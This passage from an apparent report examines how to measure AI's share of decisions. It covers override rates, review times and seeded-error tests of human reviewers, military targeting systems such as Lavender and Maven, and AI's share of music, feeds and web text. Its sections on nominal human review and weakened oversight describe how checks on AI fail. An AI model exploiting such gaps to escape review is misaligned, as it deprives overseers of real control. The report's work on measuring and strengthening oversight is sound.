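*Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention". Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations, Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company also called the fine disproportionate because so few drivers were affected, and said that it had deactivated 126 in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation. According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority has not published a total, so researchers can't use the case to calculate how many decisions the software made or what share of all deactivations they represented.

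A decision is harder to classify when a person took part, because their involvement may not have affected the outcome. In 2023 the Amsterdam court of appeal considered earlier claims by drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, and it had records of who took part, but the court found too little evidence that the review was more than symbolic.

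### Override rates

The simplest evidence of this kind is the override rate, the share of AI recommendations that reviewers reject or change. Suppose reviewers at an office receive 10,000 AI recommendations about benefit claims in a year and override 200 of them, or 2%. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Accurate AI, alert reviewers | Weak AI, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 1,200 |
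| Wrong recommendations overridden | 190 | 180 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 10 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong final decisions | 20 | 1,040 |

The reviewers catch 95% of the errors when the AI is accurate and 15% when it is weak. With the weak AI, over a tenth of all claimants get the wrong decision. The office can't tell from its override rate whether its AI is accurate or weak.

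The override rate limits how many outcomes review can change. If reviewers override 2% of recommendations, they change at most 2% of outcomes. The rate can also reveal inconsistency. If an office assigns cases at random, and one reviewer overrides 6% while another overrides none, outcomes depend on which reviewer gets the case.

Spain's police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software assigns a risk level that determines how much protection the woman gets. The officer can raise the level. The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, examined the system from outside in 2022 and reported that officers kept the software's level in about 95% of cases.

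In 2024 the New York Times described a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed. The software had rated 55 of them as at negligible or low risk. Even a useful score can produce such a result, so it doesn't prove that officers should have overridden the software more often. Suppose police assess 100,000 women. The software rates 90,000 as low risk, of whom 45 are killed, and 10,000 as higher risk, of whom 40 are killed. The women rated higher are eight times as likely to be killed, yet more than half of the victims had a low rating. To find out whether officers deferred too much, researchers would need to know what was in the files of the women rated low, including those who came to no harm, and whether an experienced officer would have seen a danger that the questionnaire missed.

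Overriding an algorithm more often doesn't always improve decisions. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail decisions in a large US city where judges could depart from an algorithm's recommendation. They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Rewarding these judges for a high override rate would mostly have encouraged mistakes.

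Reviewers may also keep quiet about errors they have noticed. From 2014 Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the result, but government figures showed they did so in fewer than one in 100 cases. Research cited by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests this was partly because the handbook told staff that the system would record every change, and a trainer warned some of them that the ministry would check and that they would have to explain themselves. Many staff may therefore have disagreed with the software more often than they changed its results.

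### Review times

Time per case is most useful for ruling out effective review. If the average review takes 10 seconds and a proper examination takes at least 100, reviewers can have properly examined at most a tenth of the cases.

ProPublica used this kind of evidence to investigate the US health insurer Cigna in 2023. Cigna's PxDx software compared each claim with a list of the diagnoses for which the company would cover a given test or procedure. Claims that didn't match went to a company doctor for a signature, since many states require a doctor to be involved before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. If reading a patient's file takes at least a minute, the doctors could have read at most 2%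 of the files.

A recorded time can be misleading if staff work on a case outside the system or sign several at once. This is less likely to explain Cigna's recorded times, because one doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a single month. Even if she had done nothing else for 160 working hours, she would have had less than 10 seconds for each.

Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it dealt with low-cost claims for care patients had already received. If a rule is simple and nearly always right, a quick signature may well be harmless, but it also adds nothing, so it would be more accurate to count the denial as automated.

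Long review times are much weaker evidence than short ones, because a reviewer may spend ten minutes reading a file and then accept the recommendation because rejecting it means filling in a form, or may leave the file open during lunch. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that no single review time suits every decision, and suggests that organisations first test how long reviewers need. It also recommends checking whether reviewers have a daily quota. An average can hide a lot of variation, so an auditor would want the time for each case, especially those with the highest stakes. Review times have also become part of the debate about military targeting.

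### Seeded-error tests

A seeded-error test can estimate how many errors reviewers miss because the number of planted mistakes is known. Overrides and review times don't show this. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls the test mystery shopping and suggests planting misleading data as well as wrong recommendations.

Suppose the benefits office with the 2% override rate adds 200 fictitious claims with wrong recommendations to its usual flow, and the reviewers catch 30 of them, or 15%. The 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 21%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain such a poor result. The reviewers sign all 200 claims, so the nominal review rate is 100% even though they miss 85% of the planted errors.

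The office can combine this result with its override count to estimate how many errors reviewers missed. If the 200 recommendations that reviewers overrode in real cases were all wrong, and reviewers also catch 15% of real errors, there were about 1,330 errors (200 divided by 0.15), and reviewers missed about 1,130 of them. The confidence interval gives a range of roughly 770 to 1,670 missed errors. The test therefore rules out the table's case of an accurate AI with alert reviewers, unless the planted errors were much harder to spot than real ones.

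A test also needs correct cases, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error, and one who rejected 15% of cases at random would probably catch about 30 out of 200. In this office the reviewers overrode only 2% of recommendations overall, so although they were inattentive, they must have noticed something in at least some of the planted errors.

The score depends heavily on how hard the planted errors are to spot. Reviewers will notice a birth date in 1826 more easily than an outdated rent figure. Taking the errors from past cases that the office later corrected would make them more realistic, but it would leave out the kinds of error that nobody has ever found.

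The number of planted errors can also change the behaviour being measured. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in images resembling X-rayed luggage, they missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If an office plants enough errors to make them common, its reviewers may catch a larger share of errors during the test than in an ordinary week. The finding also suggests that reviewers will miss a larger share of real errors as AI gets more accurate, because those errors will be rarer.

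Governments already run tests like these on human inspectors. In 2015, undercover US investigators tried to carry mock weapons and explosives through airport checkpoints, and reportedly succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. The checkpoints all had staff and scanners, so an inventory of security measures would have shown nothing wrong. Tests in an office that handles benefits or loans would be cheaper, but the organisation must be able to stop a planted error before it affects a real person.

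### How readily people defer to AI advice

Researchers have in effect run seeded-error tests in medicine. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into standard categories by how suspicious they looked. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

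| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82% | 46% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced group did much better than the others but still gave the wrong answer more than half the time. That group had only five people, so its exact error rate is uncertain. An employer who checked only the cases where the suggestion was right would have missed the difference between the groups.

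Training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The half whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the half who received unaltered advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the faulty advice made doctors score lower than they would have alone. Part of the gap may come from losing good advice in those three cases.

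Better AI can make people less careful. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua randomly assigned 181 professional recruiters to assess job applications with AI recommendations of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those with a worse AI. An organisation that upgrades its AI therefore can't assume that earlier tests of its reviewers still apply.

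Other studies have found too little deference. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists predictions from an AI that was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists' average accuracy hardly improved, because they gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement. They knew they were using a prediction tool and received a probability, whereas Dratsch's radiologists received a ready-made answer. This difference in presentation may matter, and so may the difference in tasks.

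Evidence from a real workplace is also encouraging. Staff on a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) used the fault as a natural experiment and calculated what each score should have been. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval. They could see the family's records and hear the caller's report, so they had a way to notice that a score didn't fit.

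That access to independent information may explain much of the difference between the hotline and Cigna's doctors. It also helps explain why we can't assume that people who decide benefit claims will behave like people who approve a coding agent's actions. Whether a reviewer defers depends on the task, the interface and the workload, so an office will learn more from testing its own staff than from an average of published experiments.

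### Errors nobody planted

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests using seeded-error tests to detect rubber-stamping. A reader replied that such tests concentrate on failures the testers expect and can easily construct, and that they overlook reasons an institution may not act on an error, such as fear of liability or a slow response to a correct report.

The first part of the objection has experimental support. Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules in a set of scans, and inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last one. Twenty of the 24 didn't notice the gorilla. The radiologists were good at finding nodules, so they would have scored well on a test with planted nodules.

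An office can look for errors that nobody anticipated by having independent staff decide a random sample of real cases again, without seeing the AI's recommendation or the original outcome. In the office with weak AI, 1,040 of 10,000 final decisions were wrong, so a sample of 500 would contain about 52 wrong decisions. With accurate AI and alert reviewers, a sample of the same size would contain about one. The independent staff will make mistakes too, and reasonable people sometimes disagree, so a second person should examine each discrepancy before the office counts it as an error. The method is expensive, and it can't find errors caused by a fact missing from the file. To find those, someone would have to contact the claimant.

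Testing the institutional part of the objection requires tracking what happens to an error after the reviewer sees it. Suppose the reviewers in the benefits office had reported 150 of the 200 planted errors, but their supervisors had corrected only 30. The office would still have let 85% through, and training the reviewers more would not fix the supervisors' failure to act. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of a manager who gets an alert that an employee is underperforming and sees at once that it concerns the wrong person, but has never been told how to change anything in the system. The test should therefore record whether anyone noticed the error, whether they reported it, and whether the organisation corrected it before the decision would have taken effect.

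Reviewers' fear of overruling the software is harder to test, partly because testing can increase it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring reviewers can make them less willing to question an algorithm, so employers could report the results for teams instead of individuals. Anonymous interviews about what happened the last time someone overruled the software might reveal pressures like those in the Polish job centres.

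Appeals provide evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewers, but the people who appeal aren't a representative sample. When Cigna planned to refuse one kind of test through PxDx, it expected only about 5% of patients to appeal. Survey research by the Dutch authority, reported by PPC Land, found that nearly two in five people in the Netherlands didn't know they had a right to human intervention in an automated decision. Few appeals may therefore mean only that people don't know they can appeal or don't think it worth the trouble. The share of appeals that succeed is more informative, particularly if the organisation also invites a random sample of people who didn't appeal to have their cases re-examined.

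An experiment with closed files could directly measure how much the AI's recommendation influences reviewers, which none of these checks does. The office would give the same files to two groups of reviewers, telling one group that the AI had recommended approval and the other that it had recommended refusal. If the first group approved 80% of the claims and the second 30%, the recommendation would have settled about half of the cases, which gives an estimate of about 0.5 for *a*, the degree of delegation in the decision share. Reviewers who know that the files are closed may take more or less care than usual, so the office would do best to mix the closed files in with live cases.

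## AI in military decisions

Effective human approval matters even more for air strikes than for benefit claims, because nobody can reverse a mistaken strike the way an official can correct a wrongly refused claim on appeal. Approval is only one of four steps in a use of force: finding a possible target, recommending an attack, approving it and carrying it out. AI's share can differ at each step, as in this hypothetical month of an air campaign.

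| Step | What to count | Total | Done by AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Possible targets identified | 2,000 | 1,800 | 90% |
| Recommending | Targets put forward for attack | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| Approving | Attacks authorised | 500 | 0 | 0% |
| Carrying out | Strikes in which the weapon selected the target | 500 | 50 | 10% |

The air force and a critic could truthfully give different accounts of AI's role, since people approved every attack but AI found nine in ten of the possible targets. The 0% figure for AI's share of approvals also depends on how well people reviewed its recommendations. If nobody examined the AI recommendations behind 300 of the 500 approved attacks, AI in effect settled 60% of the attacks.

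### Indicators for each step

Five indicators would cover most of this process.

| Indicator | How to calculate it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI-recommended share | Recommended targets that came from AI, divided by all recommended targets | AI and people often both contribute to a recommendation |
| Rejection rate | AI recommendations that people reject, divided by all those they review | It is low if the AI is accurate or the reviewers are careless |
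| Review time | Time spent examining targets, divided by the number examined | A long review may still be a poor one |
| Recommendations per day | AI recommendations, divided by days of operation | It rises with the intensity of the fighting |
| Autonomous weapon share | Weapons able to select targets without further human input, divided by all weapons of that type | It measures what weapons can do, whether or not anyone uses them that way |

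The rejection rate and review time have the same limits as in civilian offices. Recommendations per day are most useful alongside the number of reviewers, because together they set a ceiling on the average review time, which an outsider could calculate without seeing any target files. Ten reviewers who each work ten hours a day have 6,000 minutes in total, which allows at most 20 minutes per target if they receive 300 recommendations a day, and 2 minutes if they receive 3,000.

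### Lavender

The best-known figures on human review of military AI come from anonymous sources. Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’* that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, with little human oversight. According to Fortune (2024), the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and its list of potential targets reportedly reached 37,000 people at one point. Fortune could not verify the accounts.

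In the extract in Longreads (2024), one source said he usually spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male. At that pace, ten officers could review the 37,000 names on the list in less than three working days. The sources also said that Lavender was about 90% accurate. If that means one in ten people on the list was not a militant, the list contained about 3,700 errors.

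Checking only the target's sex would catch very few of these errors. If 100 of the 3,700 were women, officers who made only this check would remove those 100 and leave 3,600 errors on the list, and their rejection rate would be about 0.3%. The rate would be low because the check is narrow, no matter how conscientiously the officers performed it.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) did not deny that Lavender exists, according to Nover's *Israel's lethal AI*, but they disputed the account of how officers used it. Their position, as summarised by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), is that the output is advisory and people make the key decisions. The IDF's statement, quoted in The Conversation, says analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the relevant legal definitions. The IDF also rejected outright the claim that the tools were part of a policy to kill tens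 of thousands of people, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024).

These accounts may not conflict about review, because the IDF described what analysts must do and Abraham's sources described what some of them did. The sources' accounts are evidence that some reviews were rushed, but a few officers' recollections of the early part of the war can't show what the average review was like. Records of the times and outcomes of all the reviews could show that, if the army kept them.

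Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that an AI-assisted system had produced 100 targets a day in Gaza during the fighting of May 2021, compared with about 50 per year previously. He said the military attacked half of the targets the system produced. The military didn't necessarily reject the other half, since it may have run out of time or aircraft.

### Maven and the war in Iran

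US officials have said more about the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software for AI-assisted targeting. Its AI marks possible targets in images and other data, people check the marks, and the software ranks options for a strike that a person can then order. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war in Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That was ten times as many as would have been possible before Maven.

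*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. This count doesn't show what share of the targets AI recommended or how often commanders rejected its recommendations. Commanders could have received 14,000 recommendations and rejected few of them, or received 130,000 and rejected most. Saying that Maven "helped" is also vague, because it could have found a target or only displayed one that an analyst had found. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) describes the exact use of Maven in Iran as unclear.

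RTÉ reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said people would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. He also said that with AI, processes that used to take hours or days could take seconds. If people do make every final decision, faster preparation gives each reviewer more decisions to make in a day unless the number of reviewers grows too.

Targeting teams seem to have become smaller. CSIS quotes an assessment of US exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a team of about 20 people using Maven matched an Iraq war team of more than 2,000. If both teams handled the same number of targets, each person in the newer team handled about 100 times as many as each person in the older one.

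The reduction in human judgement may be much smaller than this suggests. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, said that before such technology people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If that was true of the Iraq team, its 2,000 members did as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts would. A team of 20 doing only analysis would do a third as much.

The number of people needed per strike also matters because soldiers can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues count this ability among the limits on a ruler's power. If 20 people can do the work of 2,000, far fewer can object or tell a journalist what happened, even if a person still approves every target.

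A strike on the first day of the war shows how hard it can be to determine whether a target came from AI. According to Klare, a US missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base, and US intelligence maps didn't show its new use. Klare cites a preliminary military assessment that the site had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. GZERO Media warns that people now blame AI for such mistakes even without evidence that anyone used it.

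If people entered a site in a database years ago and software later proposed striking it, both contributed to the recommendation. Investigators would therefore need to record the source of the information separately from the system that proposed the attack. AI could also help catch errors in target files. Some targeting experts hope software will compare these files with public maps and flag discrepancies for a person to examine, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV.

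The same report describes a revised US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not publish. According to the doctrine, a person initiates actions in current practice, but future systems could be ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

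If practice did change in this way, the rejection rate would lose its meaning, because nobody would have to approve each action. Officers could only intervene, as users do when they let a coding agent run with automatic approval. An officer who let an action go ahead might have agreed with it, not been looking, or had too little time.

The five indicators also don't measure dependence on a supplier. Maven's language-model functions ran on Anthropic's Claude. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, then acknowledged that the Pentagon had relied on a single AI supplier and could not easily switch on other models in classified systems. Measuring how long a military would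 need to replace a model, or to plan operations without one, would help show whether it could take back decisions it has delegated to AI.

### Weapons that select their own targets

Lavender and Maven advise people about targets. Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human input. These weapons don't always use AI. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to attack radar transmitters without an operator's approval since the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

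Counts of autonomous weapons can mislead because policy often restricts what a weapon may do. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drone, made by the US company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. If a military had 1,000 of these drones, a count based on capability would include all of them, while a count based on use would include none. A change of orders could raise the count based on use to 1,000 overnight, with no change to the drones.

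Neither Russia nor Ukraine publishes the share of its drones that can select targets. Ukrainian intelligence has described Russia's V2U drone as autonomous, and Just Security reports that it can apparently select and attack targets without an operator. The description comes from Russia's opponent and covers one model. Ukraine's drones used AI in the June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, but operators chose the final groups of targets.

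The available numbers cover AI guidance, which usually means keeping a drone on course to a target that a person has chosen. In July 2025 the software company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI guidance kits by the end of the year, enough for about 0.7% of the roughly 4.5 million small attack drones Ukraine planned to buy in 2025. Including other suppliers would raise this share, and it has probably grown since. Even a complete count of guided drones would not measure the autonomous weapon share, because a drone that only follows a target chosen by its operator does not count toward it.

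### Directive 3000.09 and the UN talks

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises this wording as ambiguous. Just Security notes that the United States has defended the vagueness, arguing that the right level depends on the circumstances. A weapon could meet this design standard even if its operators never rejected a target.

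The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it generally requires senior officials to review them. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, apparently including targeting software such as Maven. In June 2026 Trump ordered an update to the directive, according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). NDTV reports that he gave the Pentagon 90 days, making the deadline early September.

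DefenseScoop (2024) reports that a separate law requires the Pentagon to send Congress's defence committees an annual list of the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved, exempted from review or begun to review, starting by the end of 2025. The U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* allows the reports to include a classified annex. Like the registers of government algorithms, such a list doesn't show how often the military uses each system.

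The United Nations talks take place under a 1980 treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In September 2026 an expert group agreed on elements for a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. In November the treaty's members gave the group two years to develop one but did not decide whether it would be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, and decisions require consensus.

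For now, the UN talks on autonomous weapons impose no new duty to keep a person involved or to report anything. The existing laws of war still apply. They require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, but they don't require them to publish how they made each decision. A future instrument might also leave out software that only recommends targets. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) warns against confusing Lavender, which is software of this kind, with autonomous weapons.

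### Collecting figures despite secrecy

Militaries have legitimate reasons to keep current figures secret, since an enemy could use them to learn how many targets a military can process. But secrecy makes the public evidence unrepresentative. Officials tend to release figures that make a system look effective, such as the number of targets struck in a day, while people who leak information are often motivated by something that disturbed them. Collecting more reports of either kind would therefore not show how often people reject a system's recommendations.

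Some governments already publish totals about secret decisions. US courts release the number of applications for foreign intelligence surveillance that judges grant, modify and deny each year, without naming the people under surveillance. A parliament could require similar annual totals for AI-recommended targets, perhaps published after a delay of a year or two, showing how many targets were reviewed by people, how many the reviewers rejected, and how many the military attacked. It could receive figures for shorter periods in private, along with the number of reviewers.

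The law would have to cover advisory software as well as weapons. A US Senate bill (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) defines high-consequence military AI to include intelligence support for lethal targeting. Reports based on that definition could include Maven, although the defence secretary would designate which uses count.

An inspector with a security clearance could measure the quality of review by comparing recorded review times and, as in a benefits office, having independent analysts decide a random sample of closed cases again. Maven may make this easier because it combines steps that used to take place in eight or nine separate systems, so one set of records might cover a target from detection to strike. Seeded errors would be too dangerous in live operations, but an inspector could use them in exercises and publish the share that reviewers caught without describing any real target.

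A treaty body would have less access. States could declare which types of autonomous weapon they have approved, what human involvement their rules require and how many incidents they have investigated. Comparing their answers would require common definitions, and The Cove, an Australian Army publication, finds three different policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners alone. Declarations about capability would also be hard to verify, because an inspector can count drones but can't tell by looking at them whether software installed later will wait for a person's approval before an attack.

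## AI's share of cultural production and attention

Most cultural work is public, so outsiders can count it without permission, but a song or an article rarely carries reliable information about who made it. A count of works also doesn't measure how much attention they get, so AI's share of new works can be very different from the share of audience attention those works receive. A third quantity is the share of attention that recommendation systems direct, whoever made the work. An evening spent watching human-made videos that a recommendation system picked counts toward this third share, but not toward AI's share of works or of attention to them.

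### Half the uploads and few of the streams

Deezer, a French music-streaming service, has used software to detect AI-generated tracks since January 2025. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), it received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in June 2026, but they account for only 1% to 3% of streams. The table's 2025 figures come from The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026), and its January and April 2026 figures come from Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*.

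| Month | AI tracks per day | AI's share of uploads | Other tracks per day (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | – | about 10% | – |
| April 2025 | – | 18% | – |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | – |

The number of non-AI tracks uploaded hardly changed between January and April 2026, so AI music added to those uploads rather than replacing them. If non-AI uploads were still about 95,000 a day in June, AI's average share that month was about 49%. The Next Web reported that AI made up more than half of all June uploads, but Deezer claimed this only for peak days.

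Deezer judged up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent, which usually means someone had software play the tracks to collect royalties. If 85% still applies, genuine streams of AI music make up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams.

AI music's small share of streams on Deezer doesn't show that listeners have rejected it, because Deezer keeps the tracks it detects out of its automatic recommendations and editorial playlists, so few people come across them. Stream counts also cover the whole catalogue, including decades of older recordings, while upload figures cover only new tracks, and most new human-made tracks probably find few listeners too. It would be fairer to compare AI and human tracks uploaded in the same month to a service that recommends both.

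*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that over 53,000 people joined Deezer from other platforms in October 2026, and that nearly 57% of them already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a survey of eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. Many people therefore seem to have saved AI music without knowing it, though possibly very little of it. If only one saved track in 1,000 were AI-generated, a library of 840 randomly chosen tracks would still have a 57% chance of containing at least one.

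Deezer says that its detector misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. At those rates, the upload figures need almost no correction, but Deezer measured the rates itself and sells the detector. The figures also leave out songs made only partly with AI, such as a singer's recording over an AI-generated backing track.

### What recommendation systems choose

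Deezer's exclusion of AI tracks shows how much a recommendation system can affect who gets an audience. Human musicians depend on such systems too, and an unknown band may reach strangers only when software adds its song to their playlists. That song counts as human in both the upload and the streaming figures, although software decided who would hear it.

Few published figures exist for the share of attention that software directs, and most come from the platforms. In 2015 two Netflix executives wrote that recommendations influenced about 80% of the hours people streamed. A YouTube executive said in 2018 that recommendations drove more than 70% of viewing time. In 2024 Meta said that its AI recommended more than half of what people saw on Instagram. These figures are old and not comparable. Meta apparently counted only posts from accounts users don't follow, although software also ranks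 posts from the accounts they do follow.

The choice of definition can change the measured share of attention as much as it changes the share of hiring decisions. Suppose a viewer watches 100 hours of video. She searches for 30 hours of it by name, picks 50 from a menu of suggestions, and lets the next video start automatically for the other 20. Software directed 20% of her viewing if only automatic play counts and 70% if the menu counts too. If we attribute a fifth of each menu choice to the software, the share is 30%.

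Researchers can measure this influence by changing the system for some users. Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the ranked feed with a chronological one for a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users for three months around the 2020 US election. The switch greatly reduced the time these users spent on the platforms and increased the political content they saw, but did not measurably change their political attitudes or level of polarisation. The experiment couldn't measure the effects over many years, or the effects of changing everyone's feed at once.

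Personalised feeds should be compared with radio programmers and newspaper editors, who also decided what reached an audience, rather than with unlimited free choice. But a station's listeners all heard the same songs and could criticise the selection. A personalised feed is different for each user, and platforms don't have to publish a record of each ranking decision, although the EU requires one when they remove a post.

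### Correcting a detector's errors

AI-generated text is harder to detect than AI-generated music. One approach is to run software that classifies each document as human or AI, and count the documents it flags. The result depends on two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of AI documents that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of human documents that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged share combines true detections with false alarms:

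observed = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true share = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 12% of a newspaper's articles. The estimated AI share is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or about 8%. At that share, about 82 of every 1,000 articles are AI-written. The detector flags 74 of those and 46 of the 918 human-written articles, for a total of 120.

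False alarms distort the estimate most when AI text is rare. If the true share were 1%, then in a sample of 1,000 articles the same detector would flag 9 of the 10 AI articles and about 50 of the 990 human ones, or 6% in total. Publishing the uncorrected 6% would overstate AI's share sixfold. Small errors in the assumed specificity also change the corrected estimate considerably. If 12% of articles are flagged, the estimate is 6% with a specificity of 93% and 10% with a specificity of 97%.

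An AI-text detector's false positive rate can vary widely between kinds of text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran an open version of the detector Pangram on web pages archived before 2022, when hardly any AI text existed, so nearly every flag was a false positive. The detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages, but 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. The researchers therefore estimated error rates separately by language, length and type of site.

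The correction works for large groups of documents but can't determine whether AI wrote any one of them. Visokay and colleagues recount that the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review in October 2026 after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The story's author denies using AI.

### Web pages and newspapers

Visokay and colleagues applied their correction to 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, collected between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that by August 2026 about 24% of pages with at least 500 characters of text contained text that AI had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. For English pages alone, the August 2026 estimate was 32.8%.

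A Pew Research Center study of the same archive, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), reports a much lower figure. It also used the open Pangram detector, on 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots, and found signs of substantial AI writing or editing on 10% of pages in July 2026.

Pew did not correct its figure for detector errors, but that explains little of the difference between the studies. The detector flagged about 1% of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT, and Visokay and colleagues estimate that it catches about 72% of fully AI-generated English text. Correcting for those rates raises Pew's 10% to about 13%. The studies also set different thresholds for flagging a page, and Visokay and colleagues excluded short pages and extracted only the main text of the rest. Running both methods on the same pages would show how much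 each choice matters. For now, the evidence that AI text is spreading is much stronger than the evidence for how much of it there is.

Both estimates describe all pages online at one time, many of which predate ChatGPT. Pew found AI text on 35% of pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. But only 10% to 15% of pages have a date that software can read, and sites that date their pages may not be typical.

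AI text is less common on the sites that other sites link to most. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, which scores a site by the number and importance of the sites that link to it. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% in the bottom group, which consists largely of small businesses and personal sites. Over the whole period, the top group had about 4% of the pages but 30% of the total PageRank, which approximates the share of time a person would spend there if she followed links at random. AI text therefore probably makes up a smaller share of what people read than of the pages that exist. However, real readers don't follow links at random, and the archive used in the study leaves out most social media.

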